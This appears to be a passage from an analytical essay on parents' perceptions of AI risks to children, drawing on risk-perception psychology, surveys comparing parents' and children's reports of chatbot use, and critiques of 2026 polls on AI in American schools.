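Also in 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to judge how often 41 causes of death occur, after telling them the yearly toll from one. People overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes and stroke. One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, note that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much media coverage each cause gets.

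People judge risks partly by how easily examples come to mind, a tendency called the availability heuristic, so a reported suicide is likely to worry parents more than a slow loss of skill. A parent can picture a boy, his phone and the last messages. Parents have no such scene to picture when children's writing gets weaker, even if that affects far more children.

Two of the hazards in the 2013 study, vaccinations and school and college football, are close to decisions that parents make. Both scored higher on dread and unknown risk than they had in 1978, although vaccines had become safer. Concussions in football had drawn a great deal of attention, and public argument about vaccines had continued long after scientists reached a consensus. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that they cannot show what caused these shifts, and their participants were adults in general, not parents specifically.

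Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 American adults in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most of them based on real incidents. Half of the versions described only what someone was using Waso for, and participants suggested what might go wrong. The other half also described the failure, and participants judged how likely something similar was in real life.

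People mostly suggested failures they could have seen for themselves. About 28% mentioned poor answers and 27% mentioned made-up information. Few mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, though both are common in public reports of AI incidents. This fits the availability heuristic well, because chatbot users get bad answers but rarely see how a company gathered its data.

The failures that people thought most likely were different, and tended to involve misuse. Every participant who read about students generating their essays with Waso called it very likely, though only about 20 people read each version, so the unanimity is less remarkable than it sounds. Li and colleagues suspect that news coverage had made such cases familiar. Parents' concern about cheating may also come from the news, as well as from what they see of their children's homework at home.

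Participants tended to think physical harm was less likely than other kinds of harm. This fits less well with a simple reading of availability, which suggests that vivid dangers should seem more common. One participant, who had read about cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, would not ask AI for a recipe in that situation because an error could be fatal. People may expect others to be just as careful when the stakes are high. Physical harm is also the rarest kind in public incident reports, so the participants may have been right.

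These figures can't safely be applied to parents. Of the participants, 93% used generative AI, and the recruitment notice probably attracted people interested in it. Most scenarios also put the reader in the position of the chatbot's user, which makes it harder to imagine someone else using AI against you, as happens to a child shown in a fake nude image.

### Liking AI and fearing it

The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German study in the psychometric tradition, traces this finding to work by Ali Alhakami and Slovic in 1994. Slovic and his colleagues later explained it with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which a general good or bad feeling about something shapes judgements of both its risks and its benefits. On this account, a father who enjoys planning holidays with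 ChatGPT would also rate it as safer for his son, even though planning holidays gives him no evidence of its safety for children.

If parents use this shortcut, their worries about AI should rise and fall together. Research on adults in general points that way:

- Among people who strongly agreed that AI will make life easier, 67.9% saw it as an opportunity and 14.6% as a risk, according to *Understanding support for AI regulation*.
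- In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns, which ranged from plagiarism to armed drones. One factor dominated the answers.
- *Scale Development and Predictors of Fears Towards GenAI* (2026) reports a single dimension behind the fears of 303 participants, although the questions covered matters as different as job losses and human autonomy.
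- American voters tended to link the likelihoods of misuse, economic damage and catastrophe, whereas experts treated them as more independent, according to *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024).

None of this proves that feelings come before judgments about risk. Someone might conclude from good evidence that AI is both useful and fairly safe. If people agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, their answers would also form a single dimension of worry.

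In the German study, how likely people thought an AI scenario was had little or no correlation with how risky they thought it was, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. This seems to fit the affect heuristic better than the analyst's formula. But participants were estimating the chance that the technology would become reality, not the chance that it would harm someone, so a person could be sure that AI tutors are coming and have no idea whether they are dangerous.

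Parents don't fit this pattern well. In the TUC's British poll, better-off parents were more hopeful about AI in education but no less likely to have concerns. Parents interviewed by Oh and colleagues found the same qualities both attractive and worrying. An AI that can take on characters and respond to a child might help a shy child play, but the child might also grow too attached to it. Perhaps parents weigh benefits and risks separately when deciding for their own child. A poll on specific harms may also prompt worries that a general question would miss.

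### How one case becomes a national worry

Availability concerns how an individual judges risk. Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain how a whole society comes to react strongly to events that experts consider minor, a process they called the social amplification of risk.

In their account, an event sends out signals that pass through a series of "stations": scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies, friends and neighbours. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a changed version. People then respond, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and the effects of their responses can set off another round. Amplification tends to be greater when coverage is heavy, when experts argue in public, when the story is dramatic and when it carries strong symbols.

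The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. The effects can also reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese in the 1980s, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, and French producers suffered too.

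How much an event alarms people depends as much on its "signal value", meaning what it seems to reveal about future dangers, as on the harm it causes. A train crash may kill many people and cause little alarm because train crashes are well understood, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology.

This is a second reason to expect a suicide linked to a chatbot to frighten parents more than a gradual loss of skill. Most parents don't know how a chatbot decides what to write, so they may conclude from one death that any child's chatbot could contribute to another. Lawsuits and public disagreements among experts add to the coverage. Parents might also grow wary of homework tools and talking toys that had no part in the case, as buyers did with the French cheese. A gradual loss of skill produces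 no event to report, so the public could play it down, as Kasperson and colleagues say it did with the serious risks of indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

Amplifying fear of a risk can also change the risk itself. A frightened parent might ban chatbots, and the child might keep using them in secret and tell nobody when something goes wrong.

The social amplification framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because it can attribute public alarm to society amplifying the risk and a lack of alarm to society playing it down. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a full theory, and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. They also denied that there is any "true" risk apart from how people experience it, which makes it hard to say what has been amplified.

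Kasperson and colleagues argued that repeated stories about one risk draw attention away from others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this idea in 2025 and found that people who read warnings of an AI apocalypse remained concerned about AI's present harms. Their study did not test whether heavy coverage of suicides distracts parents from risks to learning, but its result is a reason not to assume that it does.

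### Trust in companies and regulators

Public reaction to a risk depends on the harm and on how people judge the institutions in charge. Kasperson and colleagues say it matters whether people think the controls are adequate, see someone to blame and consider the process fair. Trust lowers fear, according to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*. Parents who distrust AI companies will therefore probably worry more about the same product than parents who trust them. They will probably also give little weight to reassurance from its maker, such as the statement by Bondu's makers that they had received no reports of unsafe behaviour.

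Among adults in general, fear of AI and doubts about its regulation go together. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 59.8% of those who thought current rules too lax strongly feared that AI could become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought the rules appropriate. Doubts about the rules may increase fear, but fear may also cause the doubts, since a frightened person will probably find any existing rule too weak.

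People may also expect protection from the same institutions they doubt. When asked who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI, 48.9% of the Carnegie Mellon participants named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and 11.6% named users. If parents feel the same way, they will see a harmful chatbot as a failure by regulators or companies, and people tend to be angrier about a harm when they can blame someone for it.

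### Other people's children

People often rate their own chances of misfortune as lower than average, a tendency known as optimism bias. In a related pattern that communication researchers call the third-person effect, people think that media affect others more than themselves or their own families. Both ideas predict that parents will see AI as a bigger danger to children in general than to their own.

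There seems to be no published study in which the same parents answer both questions about AI. The nearest evidence, which Li and colleagues cite, is research by Jonas Oppenlaender and others on adults' views of software that turns text into images. People knew about its risks to society, such as job losses, but were largely unaware of risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. That shows a gap in knowledge, which isn't quite the same as optimism.

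Some surveys ask separately about harm to oneself and harm to others, but then combine the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked respondents to rate whether AI might harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. It then averaged those answers, together with one on human extinction, into a single score for perceived risk, which hides any difference between the risk people see to themselves and the risk they see to others.

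Parents' love for their children may make them less optimistic about some risks. Parents fear child abduction more than other adults do, according to Nieman Reports, so findings about adults in general could understate some of parents' fears for their own children. Parents might be optimistic where the outcome depends on their child's good sense, as with cheating or becoming attached to an AI companion, and anxious where it depends on a stranger or a classmate. In the British Standards Institution's poll, some parents who were concerned about AI toys would still let a child play with one unsupervised. They may have thought the danger was mainly to other families, or they may just have wanted time for chores.

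A simple experiment could settle much of this. Pollsters would ask a random half of parents how likely it is that "your child" will come to depend on a chatbot, and ask the rest about "a typical child of the same age". Lower estimates for "your child" would suggest optimism, though some parents would have good reason to give them. If a mother correctly believes that her son uses a chatbot only for homework, she is right to think he is less likely than average to become attached to it.

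## How much do parents know about their children's use of AI?

Elena, the invented mother, put the chance that chatbots would weaken her daughter's writing at 1 in 2. That estimate depends on how often she thinks her daughter uses a chatbot for essays, and she may be wrong about that. In surveys in the United States and France, fewer parents said their children use AI than children said they use it, but this gap doesn't show how many parents are mistaken.

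### What parents and children report

In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 64% of teenagers said they use chatbots and 51% of parents said their teenager does. Another 18% of parents said no, 28% weren't sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots. McClain and colleagues asked both groups almost the same question, naming the same three products (ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai), so the wording probably explains little of the 13-point gap.

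Much of the gap between parents' and teenagers' answers to Pew comes from parents who weren't sure whether their teenager uses chatbots. Among all parents, 51% said yes and 18% said no. That means 74% of those who gave a definite answer said yes, which is higher than the share of teenagers who said they use chatbots. It is therefore a little unfair to say that American parents underestimate their teenagers' use, because many of them don't know and said so when Pew gave them the option.

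YouGov ran a similar survey of 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in France in June 2026 for Interface, a Berlin non-profit. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), by an Interface researcher, reports that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 26% by parents' estimates. The other figures below come from EconoTimes' *French Parents Underestimate 11- and 12-Year-Olds’ Weekly Use of General-Purpose AI* (2026).

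| Weekly use in France | Children's reports (%) | Parents' estimates (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, ages 11–12 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Any of four kinds of AI, ages 11–12 | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| Any of four kinds of AI, ages 13–15 | 62 | 52 | 10 |
| Any of four kinds of AI, ages 16–17 | 70 | 61 | 9 |

The four kinds are general-purpose AI, voice assistants, AI built into social media and AI companions. For 11- and 12-year-olds, the gap was no larger on this broad measure than for general-purpose AI alone. French parents were therefore missing more than the AI built into other products, which a parent could easily overlook.

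Parents' underestimates probably explain only a small part of the much bigger gap among younger American children, between the 15% that Pew got from parents and the 58% that Common Sense Media got from children. In the French survey, parents' estimate was about two-thirds of the children's figure (26 ÷ 40). If American parents underestimated use by the same proportion, correcting for it would raise Pew's 15% only to about 23%. Some of the remaining gap comes from the spread of chatbots between the two surveys, and the rest probably comes from Common Sense Media counting children who had used a chatbot even once.

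Differences in definition also make the gap between parents' and teenagers' reports of AI use for schoolwork look larger than it is. In November 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed more than 1,000 adults and 348 teenagers in their households. Two-thirds of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork, but only 9% of teenagers' parents thought their child regularly did, according to the USC Center for Applied Research in Education's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*. A teenager who uses AI for one assignment a week counts towards the two-thirds, though a parent might not call that regular use. A fairer comparison is with the 26% of teenagers who used it several times a week or daily, which is still nearly three times the parents' figure.

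Parents' awareness was also low in earlier research. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, cites research in which 58% of students aged 12 to 18 used ChatGPT for schoolwork and 30% of parents knew. The review also gives the students' share as half, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Poorer parents may know less than richer ones. In the Pew survey, 42% of parents in households earning under $30,000 a year said their teenager uses chatbots, compared with 54% in households earning $75,000 or more. Lower use among poorer teenagers might explain this gap, but they seem more likely to rely heavily on chatbots. In the poorest households, 20% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in the richest. Galissaire suggested that French parents with limited digital knowledge or little time could find it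 particularly hard to discuss AI with their children, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026).

### Why the gap is not the share of parents who are wrong

Only 26% of French parents realise that their children use AI, according to the summary of Euronews' *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (2026). The other 74% probably include parents whose children rarely or never use it, since 60% of the 11- and 12-year-olds did not report weekly use.

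Suppose researchers question 100 teenagers and one parent of each, and get these invented results.

| | Teenager uses chatbots | Teenager doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent thinks so | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Parent doesn't think so | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A pollster who saw only the totals would report that 60% of teenagers use chatbots and 50% of parents think their teenager does, a gap of 10 points. But 34 of the 100 parents are wrong, because 22 don't know their teenager uses chatbots and 12 mistakenly think their teenager does. The gap is only 10 points because the two kinds of error partly cancel out in the totals (22 − 12).

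These totals could mean that as few as 10 parents were wrong about their own child's AI use, or as many as 90. The lower figure assumes that no parent thought their child used AI when the child didn't.

Pew's totals also fit a wide range of possible error rates among parents. Every parent who said yes or no could have been right, if all the missed use was among parents who were unsure or had never heard of chatbots. At the other extreme, as many as 54% of parents could have been wrong, with 36% saying yes about a teenager who doesn't use chatbots and 18% saying no about one who does. Neither extreme is likely, but both fit the totals.

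To find the real number, researchers have to compare each parent's answers with their own child's. Pew collected the data for this by choosing one teenager at random in each household, asking the parent about that teenager and then surveying the teenager. But McClain and colleagues published only the separate totals for parents and teenagers, so nobody can fill in the table for American families from their report.

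About a third of the adults in the USC study were grandparents, siblings or other relatives, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only parents and teenagers from the same households (224 households and 249 teenagers). The results were much the same, so it is unlikely that the gap came from comparing different families. However, the researchers did not report how many parents were right about their own teenager.

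The French survey cannot consist only of one-to-one pairs, because it had 168 more parents than children.

### Confiding in chatbots

Parents probably find emotional use the hardest to see, since a child can ask about fractions and about a broken friendship in the same app. In the Pew survey, 12% of all teenagers, or 18% of those who use chatbots, had got emotional support or advice from one. The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers. Galissaire reports that in France, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

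A survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland found a much higher figure. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026). The polling company Ipsos BVA conducted the survey for the French privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV. Many respondents were adults, and "personal matters" could include a question about acne, so this doesn't mean that half of children confide in chatbots.

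Parents in Europe seem to overestimate young people's emotional use of AI. Della Volpe and colleagues asked the parents in their four-country survey what young people use AI for, and asked a separate sample of 12- to 17-year-olds what they used it for themselves.

| Use of AI | Parents' belief about young people (%) | Teenagers' own use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 39 | 56 |
| Creating images or videos | 47 | 27 |
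| Personal advice | 33 | 18 |
| Companionship | 20 | 5 |

Della Volpe and colleagues suggest that parents may be picking up a public story about AI companions replacing people. The third-person effect could also explain the results, because the parents were judging young people in general. The results therefore don't contradict the French and American ones, in which parents reported less use by their own children than the children themselves did.

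Children who confide in chatbots may still confide in their parents. Young people still turn first to friends or parents with their problems, according to Ipsos BVA's *Les jeunes et l'IA* (2026). In the Ipsos BVA survey, 68% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with friends and 61% with their parents, compared with 51% with a chatbot. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 9% of teenagers would go to AI first with a difficult problem, while 40% would go to friends, family or teachers and 46% would try to solve it themselves.

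But a girl could tell her mother about a quarrel without mentioning that she had spent an hour discussing it with ChatGPT. The closest evidence on what children disclose is about bad experiences, which only a third of the American children in Common Sense Media's March survey had reported to a trusted adult. A child who finds a chatbot comforting has even less reason to mention it.

Many families have never had a conversation in which a child's use of AI might come up. Common Sense Media (2026) found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 17 had never talked with their parents about AI safety, and 42% of the parents in Pew's survey said they don't talk with their teenager about chatbots.

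Interviewing parents and children together might show how families discuss AI use, but teenagers are unlikely to reveal secrets in front of a parent. Interviewing parents and children separately, then comparing their answers, would reveal more about what parents have missed.

### Are the children's answers accurate?

Comparisons like these are only as accurate as the children's answers, and teenagers have reasons to play down some uses. About a third of the teenagers in the USC survey said their school bans AI, and they used it for schoolwork as much as the others did. To make it easier to answer honestly, the researchers also asked the teenagers how many of their friends use AI for schoolwork "even when they are not supposed to". More than 40% said most or all of their friends do, and 70% said at least some do.

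That is only weak evidence of under-reporting, because several teenagers may have the same friend in mind, and people often think others behave worse than they do. Pew's results have the same problem. Its survey found that 59% of teenagers thought students at their school cheat with chatbots at least somewhat often, but a whole class can know about one pupil who cheats.

Recruiting teenagers through their parents may also lower the figures. Of Pew's 2,067 eligible parents, 449 didn't consent, so Pew could not contact their teenagers. Those families may differ from the rest. Teenagers who took part may have hidden some of their AI use in case a parent saw their answers, which would make the true gap between parents and children wider than the surveys show.

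Over-reporting distorts estimates of rare uses the most. If 2 in every 100 teenagers who don't use AI for companionship said they did as a joke, a true rate of 5% would appear as nearly 7%. The same share of joke answers would raise a true rate of 64% by less than one percentage point.

Children may also misunderstand the categories. According to The News International, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds in the French survey said they use AI companions weekly. Only 5% of the older children surveyed by Della Volpe and colleagues used AI for companionship. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but some French children may also have counted an ordinary chatbot as a companion, which may partly explain the gap.

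### How this affects surveys of concern

A parent's worry about a particular use of AI depends on whether they think their child uses it that way and how harmful they think that would be. A father who believes an AI friend would be disastrous for his son, but is sure the boy doesn't have one, could truthfully tell a pollster that he isn't worried.

Parents' mistakes can also cancel out, making a poll look accurate. Suppose 12 of 100 teenagers confide in a chatbot, and only 4 of their parents know. Another 10 parents wrongly believe that their own teenager does. If every parent who believes it is happening worries about it, 14% of parents will say they are worried, which seems reasonable given the true rate of 12%. Yet 10 of those 14 parents have no such use to worry about, and 8 of the 12 parents whose teenager does confide in a chatbot aren't worried. A school that offered advice only to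 worried parents would miss those 8 families.

Poll results could depend on whether the question asks about "your child" or "children." Parents may report too little worry about their own child because they don't know about some of the child's AI use, and too much worry about emotional use among children in general because they think it is more common than it is. Pew's question about which uses parents would accept avoids most of this problem, since a parent can object to chatbots giving emotional support without knowing whether their teenager has tried it.

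## How much do the answers depend on the question?

In 2026, pollsters reported that most American parents want to pause AI in schools and that most favour using it there. They also reported majorities for banning chatbots during the school day and for teaching children to use AI well. Each result may accurately record how parents answered one question, but problems start when a campaigner or journalist turns it into a general claim about what parents want.

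### Do American parents want AI kept out of schools?

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, had YouGov survey 2,000 parents of school-age children in July 2026. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 75% supported a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools" and 25% opposed it. *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports that, in the institute's polling, 56% wanted schools to fully block students' use of AI, and about another quarter wanted less AI in schools than there is now.

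In the same month, the National School Choice Awareness Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes parents' choice of school, surveyed 2,053 parents. It found that 76% favoured at least some use of AI in schools and 19% wanted little or none (*Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters*, 2026).

The National Parents Union's web page *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026), which the group updates after each poll, says "Parents don't want bans." But in the group's September poll of 1,528 parents of public school pupils, conducted by the research firm Echelon Insights, 71% backed a ban on students using AI chatbots during the school day.

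EdChoice, which also campaigns for school choice, found that 60% of school parents supported AI in classrooms, according to Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026). But in *AI Readiness in US Schools* (2026), which covers 1,029 parents surveyed in July, only 40% said schools should offer AI literacy as a required or elective course.

| Poll (2026) | What parents responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, July | Pausing "the introduction of AI into schools" | 75% support, 25% oppose |
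| Terry, same institute | Schools fully blocking students' use of AI | 56% |
| National School Choice Awareness Foundation, July | How far schools should use AI | 47% actively integrate it, 30% limited or moderate use, 19% little or none, 4% unsure |
| Beecher Local, March to May | AI in classrooms | 60% support |
| *AI Readiness in US Schools*, July | AI literacy as a course | 40% |
| National Parents Union, September | Banning student chatbot use in the school day | 71% support |
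| National Parents Union, September | Teaching students to use AI effectively | 77% support |
| National Parents Union, September | Teaching students about AI safety | 85% support |

A parent could belong to both the institute's 75% and the foundation's 76%, although the two results look contradictory. A pause is temporary, and parents may take "introduction" to mean only new tools. A mother who likes the reading program at her son's school could want the district to write rules before it adds anything else, and also think AI has a limited place in education. If both polls described American parents accurately, at least 51% would hold both views (75 + 76 − 100).

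The finding that 56% wanted a full block is harder to reconcile with the foundation's results. For both polls to be right, at least 32% of parents would have to want schools to block students' use completely while also favouring some use of AI in schools. Parents could hold both views if they wanted teachers to plan lessons with AI and keep it away from pupils, but it seems unlikely that a third of them had that in mind. The foundation combined "little" and "no" AI in one answer, so at most 19% of the parents it polled wanted none. Sampling error of two or three points in each poll is too small to explain the gap.

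Some of the gap may come from who took part and who paid for the polls, and some probably comes from what parents read first. The institute asked whether they would support "such a policy", so parents had presumably just read a description of one, but the institute's preview of its results leaves that description out. Mentioning the protection of children from untested technology would have raised support, and mentioning tutoring would have lowered it. The foundation gives its answer options without the question. Without the full wording, nobody outside the two organisations can say how much of the gap comes from the questions. The institute's figure is supported by a separate experiment, though, in which 44% of parents in one group and 57% in another preferred no AI use by students.

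The way pollsters combine and label answers matters too. The foundation combined the parents who wanted active integration with those who wanted limited or moderate use. It could just as easily have combined the 30% who wanted limited or moderate use with the 19% who wanted little or none, and reported that about half of parents want AI restricted or kept out. The institute carelessly wrote that 72% of parents of high-school students "strongly support" the pause and 28% oppose it. Those figures add up to 100%, so the 72% must include all supporters, not only the strong ones.

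### Are parents against bans?

The National Parents Union openly reports that 71% of parents support the chatbot ban, but argues that the figure makes sense only alongside the 77% who want schools to teach effective use of AI and the 85% who want them to teach AI safety. It sums up parents' position as "Supervised yes. Unsupervised no." This is partly right, since at least 48% of parents must support both the ban and lessons in using AI, as the group calculates, and a school could do both. For example, a teacher could use a projector to show a class how a chatbot invents a quotation, without any pupil using the chatbot.

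But the group describes the policy that parents endorsed as a ban on student use during the school day, and doesn't mention supervision. Some parents may have pictured a teenager chatting under the desk, and others any use at all. The group also reports 86% support and only 10% opposition for what it describes as a ban on tech companies "harvesting" children's data. This seems inconsistent with the idea that parents dislike bans, though the word "harvesting" may have raised support, since few people would defend it.

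The group's main evidence against bans is a table that the group says includes every ban-versus-limit question it has asked. Of the four questions in the table, two are about screen time and one is about where schools keep laptops. The fourth is about federal rules on AI and had no ban among its possible answers. None gave parents a choice between banning AI in schools and limiting it.

The screen-time results suggest how parents might have answered if the group had offered "limit" as an option on chatbots. For pupils from kindergarten to second grade, 78% wanted schools to limit screen time without banning it, 11% wanted a ban and 7% would allow unlimited use. With a "limit" option, support for a chatbot ban would probably have been well below 71%. But Terry's summary of the institute's poll implies that parents in that poll could have asked for less AI rather than none, and 56% still wanted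 a full block.

Journalists simplified the polls in both directions. *Survey*, Rubin's November 2026 article for the education news site EdSurge, reported the National Parents Union's September results under a headline saying most parents want students to use AI in school. But the questions were about teaching, and the article itself mentions the 71% who would ban chatbots during the school day. Terry's article is titled "Parents Across Party Lines Want AI Banned From Classrooms", although the 56% figure concerned use by students, not teachers.

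Most American parents seem willing to accept tight restrictions on pupils' use of chatbots at school, and most also want schools to teach something about AI. The share who want no AI in schools at all could be below a fifth or above a half, and the 2026 polls aren't enough to tell which.

### Tracing two headline figures

The National Parents Union (2026) published a topline for its May poll, a document that lists every question with its answer options and overall results. Readers can use it to check two of the group's most prominent claims against the questions parents were asked.

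At the top of its web page on AI, the group claims that only 1% of parents "want zero screen time for learning". The figure comes from two questions. Echelon first asked all 1,527 parents whether their child's school should set a maximum daily limit on screen time for learning, and 75% said yes. It then asked only those 1,146 parents what the limit should be. Their most common answers were one hour (23%), two hours (26%) and three hours (21%). About 11 people, or 1%, chose no screen time.

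Dividing by the wrong number of parents hardly matters here, because 1% of 75% is still roughly 1%. The larger problem is that the question was about screen time, which Echelon defined as any time looking at a computer, tablet or other screen for learning, including when a teacher shows something to the class. To choose zero, a parent would have had to object even to a history teacher playing a film clip. A parent who wanted no chatbots in school but didn't mind films or typing would have chosen an hour or two, so the figure doesn't measure parents' views on AI. It also leaves out that 57% of the parents who wanted a limit chose two hours or less.

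Prothero (2026) repeated the figure in the Education Week article *Parents Don't Hate Ed Tech. They Just Want More Balanced Use*, describing it as the view of 1 percent of "parents". She did, however, keep to the subject of the question, classroom computers.

The group also claims that one parent in eight says schools "should stay away from AI altogether". No question in the topline uses those words. The claim probably comes from a question about how important it is for the child's school to focus on various things next year. For "teaching students how to use AI effectively", 12% chose "They should not focus on this at all". *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), the National Parents Union's slide deck about the same poll, supports this reading. It states that about one in eight parents think schools shouldn't touch AI, and places that statement under the results for this question.

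Parents can think a school shouldn't focus on AI without wanting the school to avoid it. A father who thinks a school should concentrate on reading and arithmetic might be among the 12% even if he has no objection to a maths program that uses AI. A mother who does want AI out of schools might have chosen "not too important to focus on", as 21% did, because that answer also expresses little enthusiasm. The 12% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of opposition to AI in schools.

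The group's statement that 63% of parents called teaching effective AI use "a priority" is based on the same question. It combines the 17% who called it one of the most important things to focus on with the 46% who called it important, but not one of the most important. By comparison, 73% put supporting pupils' academic needs among the most important things, and 61% put preparing pupils for careers among them.

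### Forbidding, agreeing and saying yes

Researchers measure the effect of wording with split-sample experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Comparing the institute's poll with the foundation's can't isolate the effect of wording because the polls differed in many ways at once.

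The best-known example dates from 1941, when Donald Rugg published results from two matched samples of Americans. Among people with an opinion, 54% in one sample said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% in the other said it should not allow them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, yet the answers were 21 points apart. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed in 1986 that most of the gap comes from people without strong views, who see both forbidding and allowing as drastic steps and so say no to either.

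Polls about AI in schools use many different verbs, including "pause", "block", "ban", "limit" and "allow". If the old result about "forbid" and "allow" holds, a pollster who asked whether schools should allow chatbots in class would find more than 71% against. But no published experiment seems to have compared these verbs with parents, and the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" has varied a good deal from topic to topic. The old result is therefore a reason to be suspicious of the 71% figure, but it can't be used to correct it.

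Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, also raises support. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% did. In another random group, about 57% agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. A newspaper could have reported either result as the majority view. Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts (2023) found that acquiescence had inflated estimates of conspiracy beliefs and political misperceptions by up to half.

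Some parents' tendency to agree with reasonable-sounding proposals could produce contradictory majorities about AI. Suppose that 20 of every 100 parents agree with any such proposal, and the other 80 are evenly divided. A poll that proposes pausing AI in schools would find 60% support (40 + 20), and so would a poll that proposes going ahead with it. The institute's question offered "support or oppose", which should reduce this effect, but a poll still has to propose either pausing or going ahead.

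Pollsters can avoid much of the problem by having parents choose between two opposing statements. The survey that Common Sense Media commissioned in November 2025 did this for the use of AI in school assignments, but each statement combined two ideas. According to Klein, one called such use "innovative" and said it should be encouraged, while the other called it "unethical" and said students should face consequences. Neither statement fit a parent who thinks it is wrong to hand in a chatbot's essay but doesn't want the school to punish anyone.

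### A missing middle and a missing "unsure"

In 1980 Presser and Schuman published experiments that offered a middle answer, such as keeping things as they are, to some people but not others. Offering it typically raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, but hardly changed the balance between the two sides.

The National Parents Union's polls seem to show the same thing, though they weren't an experiment. In May, Echelon asked parents what kind of impact AI was having on their own child, and 42% chose the option "equally positive and negative", while 22% said mostly positive and 18% mostly negative. In September, the group reported a split of 46% to 41% on whether AI helps or hurts, which leaves only 13% for any other answer. Parents were slightly favourable both times, but the September result suggests two opposing camps and hides the ambivalence that many parents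 expressed in May.

The group also subtracts the negative share from the positive share, which gives a score of +4 for AI and −24 for social media. The AI score would be the same if 4% of people were positive and everyone else saw no effect.

People who don't know what they think will often answer anyway. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. In the May topline, 14% of parents were unsure about the federal rules on AI. The institute's 75% and 25% add up to 100%, so either parents had no "unsure" option or the institute left those who chose it out of the calculation. If 15% had been unsure and the others had split in the same proportions, 64% would have supported the pause and 21% would have opposed it. The ratio would still be three to one, but support would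 be below two-thirds.

### What came before the question

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley had interviewers ask Americans whether the United States should let reporters from Communist countries such as Russia come in and send back the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes. The interviewers first asked a second group whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in, and most said it should. In this second group, 73% then said yes to the Communist reporters, presumably because refusing would have felt unfair.

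Question order may have affected answers to the National Parents Union's question about chatbot laws. Echelon asked it right after a question on whether federal policies do enough to protect children from vaping, guns, social media, AI and the internet. Parents who had just been thinking about guns and vaping may have been more likely to call for protective laws. Echelon shuffled the items within each question and reversed the answer scales for some parents, but it seems to have kept the questions themselves in a fixed order, so these steps wouldn't remove the influence of an earlier question.

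News can have a similar effect. The group's September poll ran from the 7th to the 11th, days after New York City and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI in their public schools. Some parents may have been reacting, favourably or not, to news of the restrictions.

### What parents think "AI" means

Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) tested whether the term researchers use for a computer system that makes decisions about people affects how the system is judged. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, the choice of a term such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence" changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

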